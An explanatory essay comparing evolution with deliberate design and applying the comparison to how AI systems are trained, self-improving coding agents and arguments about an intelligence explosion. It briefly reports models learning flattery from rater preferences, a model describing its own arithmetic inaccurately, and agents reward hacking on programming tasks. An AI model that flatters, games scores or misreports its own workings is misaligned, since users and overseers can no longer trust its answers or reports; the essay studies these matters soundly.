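In *Evolutions Are Stupid*, Yudkowsky considers a hypothetical gene B that gives a 5 per cent advantage, but only alongside gene A. While only 1 per cent of the population has A, B's average advantage is 0.05 per cent, and a new copy of B has a 0.1 per cent chance of spreading. A may take a thousand generations to become common.

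Two interdependent mutations could arise in the same newborn, but if each has odds of 1 in 100 million, this would happen about once in ten billion generations in a population of a million. A programmer can write a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, even if some are useless until the others exist.

Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, describe how much interactions between the letters of a genome can limit selection. They start with a random genome of 5 million letters. If no letter affects the value of any other, selection eventually finds the best possible genome, changing about three-quarters of the letters. If every letter affects the value of every other, the population stops improving after about ln(3 × 5,000,000 − 1), or roughly 17, beneficial mutations. By then every possible single-letter change would reduce fitness,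 even though nearly the whole genome is still random.

Real genomes are somewhere in between. In the extreme case, an engineer could leave the peak by changing 50 letters at once, but would have no idea which 50 to change. Changing many parts together helps only someone who can predict what the combination will do.

Designers can also pass through versions that don't work, whereas every ancestor of a living animal had to survive. A mechanic can leave an engine in pieces on the bench for a week. In human eyes, nerve fibres run across the front of the retina and leave through a hole in it, which creates a blind spot. Octopus eyes have no blind spot because their fibres run behind the retina. For natural selection to reverse our retina would presumably take many generations of animals that saw worse than their parents.

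Yampolskiy (2016), in *On the Origin of Samples*, writes that "low-fitness moats" surround designs that evolution could not reach. Such moats may not be common, because with 3 billion letters of DNA to vary, there may nearly always be a way around. Yampolskiy suggests that synthetic biologists try to build an organ that could not have evolved. This would be a good test if someone could prove that the organ could not have evolved.

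Natural selection also produces unexpected results by putting old parts to new uses. Yudkowsky's example in *The Wonder of Evolution* is squirrels, which jump between trees. A slightly more aerodynamic body lets them jump farther, and some squirrels now glide. If birds died out, he suggests, the descendants of those squirrels might have wings in ten million years. Each stage would have been useful at the time, without being a preparation for flight.

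### Borrowing, and keeping what was learned

Animal species rarely exchange genes, so each has to find its own solutions. If snakes evolve a better venom, foxes don't benefit. One commenter on *Surprised by Brains* pointed out that when early humans acquired better brains, the improvement could spread only as humans themselves spread, since chimpanzees had no way of getting it. Inventions can also spread between human groups by imitation, and a designer can reuse parts from a different kind of machine. The Wright brothers, who ran a bicycle shop, drove the propellers of their aeroplane with bicycle chains.

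Bacteria are an exception, because some take up loose DNA from their surroundings. In *Recombination dramatically speeds up evolution of finite populations*, Cohen found in simulations that this can greatly speed up adaptation, particularly in populations of intermediate size. Taking up DNA this way is also one reason antibiotic resistance spreads between species. But bacteria take up whatever DNA they come across, while an engineer can look for a part that solves a particular problem.

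Genes also preserve very little of what animals learn during their lives. Yampolskiy quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who wrote that engineers can use a kind of "unnatural selection" with explicit plans and goals, in which acquired characteristics are passed on. A team can use what it learned from one aeroplane, including what went wrong, to design the next. Natural selection keeps no record of what went wrong, so a harmful mutation that it removed a thousand generations ago can arise again and have to be removed again.

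Minsky also wrote that many computers keep spare copies of their most important programs and check them for errors, while no animal does anything similar with its genes. He presumed that animals can't evolve this because it would stop mutation and leave their descendants unable to adapt. That reasoning seems doubtful, because natural selection normally favors what is useful now, even if it will cause trouble later. Cells do proofread and repair their DNA, and a better explanation for why they don't do it perfectly may be that it would take too many resources.

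### Two observers who had never seen a brain

Borrowing and record-keeping help a designer build on earlier work. Predicting which designs will work is a different advantage, and the subject of *Surprised by Brains* (2008). Yudkowsky imagines two agents who have watched the universe since it began but have never seen an intelligence before, and who are arguing about the first humans with language.

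The Believer predicts that many brains, each building on the others' work, will design complex machines within centuries. The Skeptic had imagined brains working perhaps 50 per cent faster than natural selection, and objects that animals have had brains for hundreds of millions of years without designing such machines, and that a hand axe is far less impressive than a dividing cell. The Skeptic also argues that it takes millions of real-world tests to find out whether a change is an improvement, and can't see how brains would avoid them.

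The Believer's answer is abstraction, which means predicting how untried designs will perform from a few tested ones. It works because the space of designs is "compressible", meaning a short description covers many cases. The Skeptic thinks this sounds like clairvoyance.

There is nothing mysterious about it in practice. Suppose you want a wooden or metal beam, and you can choose from ten widths, ten depths, ten lengths and ten materials. That makes 10,000 possible beams. For long beams of this shape under a given kind of load, stiffness is proportional to

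material constant × width × depth³ / length³.

Once someone has discovered this rule, a designer can test one beam of each material and calculate the stiffness of the other 9,990. The designer also knows that doubling a beam's depth makes it eight times stiffer, even if nobody has ever made one that deep. A blind search would require building each beam to measure its stiffness.

The Skeptic's best question is why chimpanzees, which share most of their evolutionary history with humans, are not nearly as good as humans at trading ideas. The Believer has no settled answer, but suggests that learning may compound as a child grows up, that there may be a threshold in how thinking works, or that there may be feedback once a brain can control itself. This is a gap, because abstraction alone does not explain why humans advanced so far beyond their close relatives.

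In Yudkowsky's imagined debate, the Believer's most daring forecast is that brains a billion years from now could design a machine with a thousand parts in as little as ten years. That was far too cautious, since car makers already design machines with tens of thousands of parts in less time. But Yudkowsky wrote both speakers' lines knowing what had happened. When a reader asked how this was more than a surface analogy, he agreed that it wasn't, and said that if it proved anything, the debate would have ended there.

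Another reader objected that the space of all possible computer programs can't be compressed as a whole, so nobody should assume that abstraction will help in a search for minds. A third replied that programmers search that space all the time, and succeed because their programming languages keep them in a small, orderly part of it. Engineers have since built some very capable programs through this kind of search, which supports the reply.

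### What evolution finds and engineers miss

A physical test includes everything present, even what a forecaster would not have thought to include. In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used artificial evolution to configure a chip whose connections a computer can rewrite. He wanted a circuit that could tell a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000. He let evolution use 100 cells in one corner of the chip and gave it no clock, the steady pulse engineers normally use to measure time. Without a clock the task looked nearly impossible, because the chip's components switch in billionths of a second and each cycle of the tones lasts hundreds of thousands of times longer.

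A computer loaded each generation's 50 configurations onto the real chip, scored how well each one's output distinguished the tones, and bred from the best. After about 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks, the circuit worked almost perfectly. Most of the cells were unnecessary. A few cells had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson held them at a constant value, presumably because they affected their neighbours through the power supply or some other physical side effect. An engineer would have treated effects like these as faults to suppress.

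Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, also at Sussex, got an even stranger result when they tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular repeating signal. How We Get To Next's *Superintelligence Now!* describes how they varied the connections between transistors and kept the arrangements that came closest to the right output. Eventually one gave a clean signal, although nothing in it could have generated an oscillation. The circuit was working as a radio, using the tracks on the circuit board as an antenna to pick up faint radio waves from nearby computers, and amplifying them.

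Both results show why blind search can find things an engineer would not think of, and why those things can fail in new conditions. Thompson's circuit worked less well on a different part of the same chip and was reliable only within a range of about 10 degrees Celsius. Bird and Layzell's circuit would have been useless in a room without computers. Selection acted only on how the circuits performed in testing, so it did not prepare them for other conditions. Organisms face more varied conditions and are usually less fragile, but they have the same problem when their surroundings change.

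Evolution can also test many variants in parallel. Ten billion *E. coli* bacteria in a flask will probably produce nearly every possible single-letter change to their genome within a few generations. No laboratory could build and test that many variants one at a time.

Engineers sometimes choose blind search for this reason. In 1993 the American chemical engineer Frances Arnold wanted an enzyme to work in a solvent that normally stops it working. She made random mutations in its gene, tested the resulting enzymes and repeated the process with the best. The third round produced an enzyme 256 times as active in the solvent as the original. It had ten mutations, and nobody at the time could have predicted that this combination would help. Arnold shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this method. Some AI systems now search for computer programs in a similar way, except that a language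 model proposes the variants.

### Is design just trial and error?

Arnold deliberately used a method that the American psychologist Donald Campbell thought all discoverers have to use at some point. In a 1960 paper on creative thought, he argued that every real gain in knowledge depends on "blind variation and selective retention". If you already know which idea will work, you aren't discovering anything, so a discoverer has to try ideas without knowing which will succeed and keep the ones that do.

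Campbell recognized that people take short cuts. A person who can see a wall doesn't have to find it by walking into it, and someone who can imagine a plan failing doesn't have to carry it out. But he argued that these short cuts are products of earlier blind variation, and that they still involve some trial and error, even when it happens only in thought.

This seems largely right, but it weakens the contrast with natural selection less than it might appear to. In late 1901 the Wright brothers tested up to 200 small model wings in a wind tunnel they had built themselves. They did not know beforehand which shape would be best, so the search was blind to that extent. But they expected a model to behave like a full-sized wing, and a bad model wasted a few minutes, whereas a bad glider could have killed them. They could also find a pattern in the results and use it to choose proportions for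 their next glider. A trial-and-error search in which most of the errors happen in a wind tunnel or in someone's head can go thousands of times faster than one in which every error is an animal that dies or fails to breed.

Another version of the objection is that most designers mainly copy. Yampolskiy notes that Windows XP reused code from Windows NT, much as related species share DNA, and that aeroplanes still had ashtrays when they no longer needed them, because removing an outdated feature can cost more than leaving it in. Researchers who study cultural evolution, or how skills and customs change as people pass them on, argue that copying can produce excellent technology that nobody understands.

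The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives the example of bitter manioc, a root crop that contains cyanide. The Tukanoan people of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash it, separate the fibre and starch from the liquid, and leave the solids for two days before baking them. Boiling the roots would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate sickness, but someone who did only that could be slowly poisoned over many years. A cook could not easily discover this danger by skipping a step as an experiment. It is therefore safest to copy the whole procedure, and Henrich argues that it probably accumulated over generations without anyone working out the chemistry.

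In 2019 the cognitive scientist Maxime Derex and colleagues tested this idea with a wheel that rolled down a sloping track. People could slide four weights along its spokes to make it go faster. Each person had five tries, then passed the last two arrangements and their speeds to the next person in a chain of five. The wheels got faster along the chain, but when the researchers asked people to predict which of two wheels would be quicker, people later in the chain did no better than the first. In another version, people could also pass on a written theory. The theories did not make the wheels faster, and they tended to narrow what the next person tried, because most covered only one of the two physical effects that mattered.

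So people can improve a machine without understanding it, and some of the speed of human technological progress comes from copying designs and keeping the better ones rather than from foresight. But the experiment gave each person only five tries and no instruction in mechanics. Someone who knew the physics of rolling wheels could have calculated a good arrangement before the first try.

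## How far today's AI systems are designed

AI companies build machines they don't fully understand. Their engineers write the program that trains an AI system, but they don't specify most of what the trained system does. Every current system counts as a designed mind, but it is less obvious that its inner workings came from design in the sense of a search guided by a goal and a forecast.

### Training by gradient descent

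A neural network is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers called weights, and a large network has hundreds of billions of them. People choose the architecture (how the calculation is laid out), the training data, and the objective (a formula that scores the network's errors). A language model trains mostly on text, and its basic task is to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. If the model gave the correct token a probability *p*, its error is −ln *p*. A probability of 25 per cent gives an error of 1.39, and 50 per cent gives 0.69.

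The weights start as random numbers. The computer then repeats four steps, often millions of times:

1. Run the network on a batch of examples and calculate the average error.
2. Work backwards through the calculation to find how the error would change if each weight rose slightly. This is called backpropagation.
3. Move every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error.
4. Take a new batch and start again.

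In symbols, new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope.

Suppose a network has one weight, *w*, and predicts *wx*. If *w* is 3 and *x* is 2, it predicts 6. If the right answer is 10, the squared error is 16. The slope of the error with respect to *w* is 2 × (6 − 10) × 2 = −16, so raising *w* slightly will reduce the error. With a learning rate of 0.01, *w* becomes 3.16. Judging by the slope, the error should fall by 2.56, and it actually falls by 2.46. With a learning rate of 0.1, the same calculation gives a fall of 25.6, which is more than the whole error, because the slope is a good guide only to small changes in *w*.

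So gradient descent relies on predictions of which changes will help, but these predictions are very limited. Backpropagation predicts the effect of changing each weight, using roughly as much computation as two extra runs of the network. Testing a trillion weights one at a time would take a trillion runs. But the predictions cover only one small step, and only the error on the training examples.

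Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), made a related criticism in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton*. He said that gradient descent finds a solution to the problems a network has seen, but that nothing in it makes the network handle new problems well. When networks do handle them well, he credits researchers who kept adjusting things until something worked. This probably goes too far, because in some simple networks gradient descent provably settles on the solution with the smallest weights, which often works well on new data. But he is right that researchers try many versions and keep the better ones, so development involves trial and error outside training as well as during it.

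Developers also choose the training objective without directly choosing the behaviour it produces. After the first stage of training, companies often train a model further on people's ratings of its answers. *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* describes how raters tend to prefer agreeable, confident answers, so models learn to flatter even though nobody intended them to.

The table compares gradient descent with other ways of searching.

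| Method | Source of variation | Evaluator | Foresight | Inheritance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Mutation and sex | Survival and reproduction in the present environment | None | Genes, but very little of what an animal learned |
| Animal breeding | Mutation and sex | A breeder's preferences, as well as survival | The breeder has a goal but can predict offspring only roughly | Genes of the chosen parents |
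| Evolutionary algorithms | Random changes and recombination | A scoring formula that a programmer wrote | Usually none for individual variants | Copies of the best scorers |
| Gradient descent | A calculated change to all the weights | Error on training examples | One small step | All the weights, including everything learned so far |
| Hand engineering | Engineers' ideas | Calculations, then physical tests | Many steps, though often mistaken | Plans, parts and records, including records of failures |

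A typical training run has only one network, so nothing in it corresponds to differences in reproduction. Each step passes on everything learned so far, a kind of inheritance that Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, call "Lamarckian", after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck.

### Does design bring understanding?

In the same interview, Sutton contrasted designed things with replicated ones as part of a larger claim about the history of the universe. Parents can make intelligent children without knowing how intelligence works. He said designed intelligence is "intelligence that we do understand how it works", so we can change it in different ways and at different speeds.

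This is a poor description of today's language models, and Sutton might well agree. He told Patel that they are "so uncontrolled, so unknown", and he thinks they are a dead end. His claim seems mostly about the AI he expects researchers to build once they have worked out the principles of intelligence.

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, can explain some of it. In March 2025 a team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, traced how one model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Patterns of activity representing Texas came first and led to the answer, Austin. When the team replaced the Texas patterns with ones for California, the model answered Sacramento. Because changing the supposed cause had the predicted effect, this is good evidence that the team traced the process correctly.

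But the team said that its method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried. Even then, it captured only part of the calculation, and understanding a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours. Nor could the researchers rely on the model's own explanations. It added 36 and 59 by estimating the total along one path and working out the last digit along another. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, its answer described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

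Later in 2025, researchers at OpenAI trained small language models with nearly all their weights fixed at zero. The models had so few connections that people could follow how one closed a quotation mark, but such models need far more computing than ordinary ones of similar ability. In December, a team at Google DeepMind said it was shifting from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks to more limited methods that help with particular safety problems.

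Engineers understand the training process much better than the models it produces. They can read every weight and rerun any calculation exactly, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain, but they usually can't say what a given weight is for. They can still change a model by changing its data or objective and retraining it, much as breeders changed dogs without knowing about DNA.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built", a phrase he credited to his co-founder Chris Olah. *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* instead likens today's AI to a bridge, because people fix the objective, and argues that future AI should be more like a forest. In its comparison, an engineer specifies every beam of a bridge, while a forester controls soil, water, light and seeds and lets the trees grow.

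Today's AI systems are partly designed and partly grown, since people choose the objective but not the mechanism that meets it. The word "grown" can mislead, though, because an acorn contains genes that natural selection has already shaped, whereas a network starts with random weights. Training therefore has to find the working arrangement as well as build it.

### When a language model proposes the changes

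Some recent systems combine design and selection by using a language model to generate changes to a program and keeping the ones that pass a test. The best known is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). A person supplies a starting program and a way to score it. The system picks a promising program from its database and gives it to a language model, along with other successful programs and their scores. The model generates an edit, and the system runs the new program, scores it and adds it to the database.

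*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares AlphaEvolve's language model to a source of mutations and its scoring program to a fitness function. Unlike blind mutations, the model's suggestions can be based on similar changes that have worked before, because it has learned from a great deal of code. AlphaEvolve needed thousands of suggestions, while FunSearch, an earlier system with smaller models, used millions.

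AlphaEvolve's most famous result was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best method of its kind, from 1969, needed 49. On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75 per cent of cases and beat it in about 20 per cent. It also sped up an important calculation in the training of Google's Gemini models by an average of 23 per cent over the version experts had written, which cut total training time by 1 per cent.

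Some of its products are easy to understand. One is a rule for deciding which machine in a data centre should take a new job. If the job would use a fraction *c* of a machine's free processing power and a fraction *m* of its free memory, the machine's score is

−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*).

A machine scores −3 if the job would take half its processing power and half its memory, and −5.25 if the job would take 80 per cent of the processing power and 20 per cent of the memory. The rule therefore avoids machines that would run out of one resource while much of the other sat idle. It recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity. Novikov and colleagues chose it over a neural network partly because engineers could read and debug it. Search can thus produce something people understand if they limit it to candidates they can read.

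*CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, has since matched or beaten AlphaEvolve's early published scores on five of nine benchmarks. In September 2026, OpenAI announced the result of a far more ambitious search. It said about 10,000 of its agents had produced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. According to Lo and Zhao, the agents shared findings and built on the promising ones for about 88 hours, then spent 17 hours writing and checking the proof in a form a computer could verify. Google still uses AlphaEvolve, and Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that it has become a regular tool for designing the company's AI chips.

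Giving AlphaEvolve a starting program and a way to score it takes more human work than it sounds. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using the system spent many months working out which goals and scores would lead it to valid solutions.

The evolutionary part may also matter less than it seems. Novikov and colleagues did get worse results on both problems they tested when they removed it by giving the model the same starting program every time. But *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) found that much simpler methods can match evolutionary ones. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 runs of four similar systems. The most common edit only changed a number, and about 30 per cent of the lines added were exact copies of lines the system had deleted earlier. After 100 rounds of search,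 the best program was typically only four to six edits away from the starting one. This suggests that much of these systems' success comes from what the language model had already learned.

### Agents that edit their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same method to the program doing the editing. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical system that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are almost never available in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine uses tests instead.

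The experiment starts with a simple coding agent, which is a language model surrounded by software that lets it read and edit files. In each round, an agent from an archive of agents studies a record of its own failures, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code, leaving the language model unchanged. The modified agent joins the archive if it can still edit code. Better agents are more likely to be chosen for further modification, but every agent in the archive has some chance.

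After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the real software problems in a benchmark called SWE-bench, up from 20 per cent at the start. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The SWE-bench score reached only 39 per cent when the original agent proposed all the changes, and 23 per cent when the system kept just the latest working version. The best agent's ancestors included two versions that did worse than their parents, so keeping apparent failures was useful.

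Forecasts were still unreliable. Li, Li and Li (2026) point out in *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* that two agents tried to add the same feature, finer control over editing, but one scored 23.3 per cent and the other 40.5. They also list what people supplied, including the first agent, its tools, the tests and the rules for choosing parents, so people decided what counted as an improvement even though the AI chose the changes.

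Later systems have scored much higher. The system in *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) improved from 50.8 to 93.3 per cent on Polyglot, and *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists it at 78.3 per cent on a set of 60 SWE-bench problems. Much of the difference between the new and old systems reflects a better language model, since the new one started well above the old one's final Polyglot score. But the new system's method also relies less on luck. Before editing an agent, it can compare the agent's failures on several tasks, or compare the agent with an unrelated one that tried the same task, which helps separate a real weakness from a one-off mistake.

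AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI, is aimed at AI research. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used one agent to rewrite the code of another, which then worked on problems such as training a model or improving an algorithm. Each version had the same budget, and the system kept a rewrite only if it did better on data never shown to the agent being rewritten. In eight days it tried 99 rewrites and kept seven, raising the average score from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749.

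The gains carried over to four other benchmarks, including weather forecasting, which was unlike anything in the selection tests. The final agent matched or beat the human-built one on all four. On a separate set of programming tasks, it also did less reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without doing the real job better. Its rate was 32 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for the starting agent and 39 per cent for the human-built one.

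The improved agent was not clearly better at improving agents. Srikanth and colleagues put a version from halfway through the run in charge of the rewriting and compared it with the human-built agent. After three runs each, the average scores were 0.780 and 0.782, too close to separate. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a later research system that can edit its own software, but reports that all the system's discoveries so far came from the unedited version.

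AIDE² is also evidence that design doesn't always bring understanding. Its agents consist of ordinary, readable code, yet their makers find them hard to interpret and don't know which parts improve performance. One rule was supposed to stop the agent from choosing a solution that had scored well by luck, but when the researchers replayed past runs, they found that the rule had never changed a choice. Parts with no effect are common in living things, and they appeared here within eight days.

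### What AI inherits from human minds

In all these systems, the language model learned most of what it knows from text that people wrote. Those people had evolved brains and had learned their languages, mathematics and programming from earlier people. A model that learns to predict their writing therefore picks up some of the results of both biological and cultural evolution. For example, it can explain how to make bitter manioc safe to eat, although its makers never had to risk poisoning to find out.

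This inheritance makes later training possible. Suppose a model has to write a solution 1,000 tokens long, choosing from 100,000 possible tokens at each step, and only one solution is right. A random network would succeed about once in 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ tries, so it would never get a reward to learn from. In reality many solutions would work, but random text would still almost never be one of them. If training on human text raises the success rate to 1 in 100, trial and error can raise it further. Patel told Sutton that imitation lets a model get some answers right, after which it can learn from experience.

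Sutton was not persuaded. He said that language models mimic people who have a model of the world, without having one themselves, and that methods that learn from experience always eventually outperform methods built on human knowledge. His best example is AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself and became stronger than AlphaGo, an earlier program that had started from human games. AlphaZero shows that a machine can become superhuman at something without human examples. But people gave it the rules, which specified exactly which moves were legal and who had won, and most of the world does not come with rules like that.

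A language model is a designed mind, but much of the content it inherits from people was not designed. Someone who explained long division on a website in 2009 probably had no thought of building an AI. Engineers deliberately collected that explanation, but they did not create the skill in it. The model's intelligence therefore did not arise independently of ours.

### Is pretraining more like evolution or learning?

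Researchers disagree about what to compare with pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. In 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called it "crappy evolution". A foal can stand within a couple of hours of birth because evolution has already prepared its brain. On this view, pretraining prepares a network before anyone uses it, and anything the network picks up during a conversation corresponds to learning within a life. The amounts of training data fit this view quite well. A large model trains on trillions of tokens, while a child may hear around 100 million words by adolescence, so the model seems to need pretraining to provide much of the preparation that a child is born with.

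The opposing view is that pretraining resembles an animal's own learning, because it adjusts individual connections in response to detailed experience. The human genome's 3 billion letters can hold 6 billion bits, and a brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. That is about one bit for every 17,000 connections, so genes can't set them one by one. Evolution has to provide rules for growing a brain that can learn. Pretraining sets every weight separately and stores particular facts in the network, such as the capital of Texas, that no genome contains.

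Sutton and Patel argued about whether people go through anything like pretraining. Patel pointed to school and to children copying their parents. Sutton replied that infants mostly try things and see what happens, that school is an exception, and that squirrels learn about the world without it. In his view, animals never get examples of the right action, only the consequences of their own actions. That seems too strong for humans, since a child learning to cook manioc does get such examples. But he is right that most animals keep learning throughout their lives, while the weights of most language models stay fixed once training ends.

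Neither comparison fits well, since evolution and learning are separate in animals only because genes can't record what a brain has learned. Every child has to start again, as Sutton noted, but a digital mind could learn something once and pass it to all its copies.

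## What happens when minds improve the design of minds

A digital mind that could pass on what it had learned might also pass on better ways of learning. Evolved minds have been able to do little of this. Brains invented farming and calculus but could not redesign themselves, so gains in knowledge did not change their underlying mechanism. A mind that can improve minds removes that limit, because the improved mind can look for the next improvement. AI researchers call this recursive self-improvement.

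### Good's intelligence explosion

The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War, made the classic version of the argument in his 1965 paper "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human, however clever, at all intellectual activities. His argument then runs:

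1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
3. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.
4. So the first ultraintelligent machine would start an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that this machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

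The second step follows from the definition, but the third does not. A machine that designs better than any human may still be unable to improve much on itself. Suppose it scores 200 on some scale of ability and designs a successor that scores 210, which designs one that scores 215, and so on, with each gain half the size of the last. Every machine is better than its maker, but none reaches 220.

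Good's definition is also stricter than the argument requires. A system that was bad at poetry could start the process if it was good enough at AI research, and a system that only helped human researchers could start a weaker version of it.

### The process and its products

In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, Yudkowsky argues that the past is a poor guide to what happens when minds improve the design of minds. He distinguishes the object level, the things a process optimises, from the meta level, the process that optimises them. Before humans existed, cats and butterflies were on the object level, while mutation, sex and natural selection were on the meta level. A cat is far more complicated than the process that made it, because billions of years of selection shaped cats but did almost nothing to improve selection itself.

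Occasionally a product of evolution changed how evolution works. Yudkowsky's examples are sex, cells and DNA. He thinks a good programmer would come up with ideas like these within ten minutes, yet their effects were so large that biologists divide the history of life by them. He probably understates how often this happens, since genes that link the development of an animal's limbs also change which mutations are likely to help. But natural selection continued throughout, and no species redesigned it.

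Human knowledge has grown in much the same way. Each discovery makes others easier, but the brains making the discoveries are like those of the first farmers. Writing and the scientific method improve how people think, though not very deeply. Yudkowsky remarks that whoever discovered Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence, did not start reasoning by it automatically, because people can't rewrite their own brains.

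He therefore thinks that people who extrapolate past economic growth should instead plot what an optimising process produces against the optimising power that goes in. In the past that power stayed roughly constant for long periods. An AI that redesigned itself would increase it, so progress over time would look completely different even if each unit of power produced no more than before. If the AI were too weak, nothing would happen, just as nothing happens if you tell a chimpanzee to rewrite its brain.

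One objection is that each further gain in intelligence might require exponentially more redesign. Yudkowsky replies that natural selection acted on our ancestors with roughly constant power and did not seem to need exponentially more time for each gain. This reply is weak because nobody has a scale for judging whether two steps in human evolution were equal gains in intelligence. He concedes that such analogies support qualitative predictions at best.

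### Returns on reinvestment

The objection is really about a number. Suppose each improvement makes possible another one *k* times as large. If the first has size 1, the total after *n* rounds is

1 + *k* + *k*² + … + *k*ⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − *k*ⁿ)/(1 − *k*).

When *k* is below 1, the total never exceeds 1/(1 − *k*) times the first improvement. That is twice the first improvement when *k* is 0.5, as in the example of the machines that never reach 220, and ten times when *k* is 0.9. When *k* is exactly 1, every round adds the same amount and the total grows without bound. When *k* is above 1, the total grows faster and faster until it meets some limit.

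Yudkowsky compares this threshold to the one in a nuclear reactor, where each atom that splits releases neutrons that split an average of *k* more. In Chicago in December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team raised *k* to 1.0006, and the reaction then doubled about every two minutes.

A small difference in *k* near 1 is hard to see at first but eventually has a large effect on the total. After three rounds, the total is 2.71 if *k* is 0.9 and 3.31 if *k* is 1.1. After 50 rounds, the totals are about 10 and about 1,164.

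The formula measures progress in rounds rather than years, and rounds can get shorter. In 1996 Yudkowsky imagined computers whose speed doubles every two years, and supposed that the researchers run on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, but the researchers now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year and the third takes six months. If this pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. In reality something would limit the speedup, such as the time it takes to build a chip factory.

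There is also no reason for *k* to stay constant. Researchers usually find the easy improvements first. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years took 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. If *k* starts at 1.2 and falls by 0.1 each round, the improvements grow for two rounds, which could be mistaken for the start of an explosion, but they later shrink, and the total stops at about 8.4 times the first improvement.

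*k* could also rise, particularly when AI takes over the last jobs that people still do. If people do 20 per cent of the work and AI does the rest instantly, the work can go at most five times as fast as before. If people do 2 per cent, it can go up to 50 times as fast, and halving their share doubles that limit. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and it implies that automating the last few per cent of AI research could matter more than automating the first 80.

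### Hanson's objections

In late 2008 Robin Hanson, the economist who compared hard steps in evolution to locks, debated this with Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Hanson accepted that AI could speed up growth enormously. He had estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 1,000 years under farming, and every 15 years under industry. If the next jump was as large as the last two, he expected the economy to double every few weeks. But he doubted that a single project could improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind.

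He had three main reasons. Innovations spread to rivals, who buy the product, hire the staff and copy the idea. To grow, a company that makes better tools still needs chips, electricity and parts from thousands of others, which share in the gains. And history contains very few jumps of this kind. The farming and industrial revolutions both spread across many societies, and neither let one small group take over the world.

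Hanson's favourite case was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory in California developed the computer mouse and early hypertext in the 1960s. Engelbart wanted his team to use its tools to build better tools, then use those to build still better ones. His ideas were good, and most office workers now use them, but his laboratory never pulled ahead of everyone else.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools did not improve the most important part of the system, the human brain. A mouse makes it quicker to edit a document but doesn't make its user better at having ideas, so each gain contributed very little to the next. He said the same about the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which did not change people's brains. As for leaks, he argued that a change to the internal design of one AI might be useless in a rival with a different design, and that a rival could not copy it in time if the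 whole process took days.

Hanson objected that Yudkowsky was relying on untested abstractions. He wanted distinctions like the one between object and meta levels to explain familiar cases, such as the growth of firms, before anyone used them to predict an unprecedented one. This was a fair demand that Yudkowsky never really met. His argument gives a good reason to think that *k* could be higher for AI than for office tools, but no reason to put it above 1.

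Hanson has been right about leaks so far. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei's view that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. But a lead of a few months could become much bigger if AI begins to speed up its own development. If the pace doubled, a company six months ahead would be ahead by what used to be a year's progress.

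### How much AI research AI does

The early experiments suggested low returns. AlphaEvolve cut the training time of Google's own language models by only 1 per cent, and the agent that AIDE² produced was no better than its human-built counterpart at improving other agents. By 2026, however, the leading companies were using AI throughout their research, and one had published figures.

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the real gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

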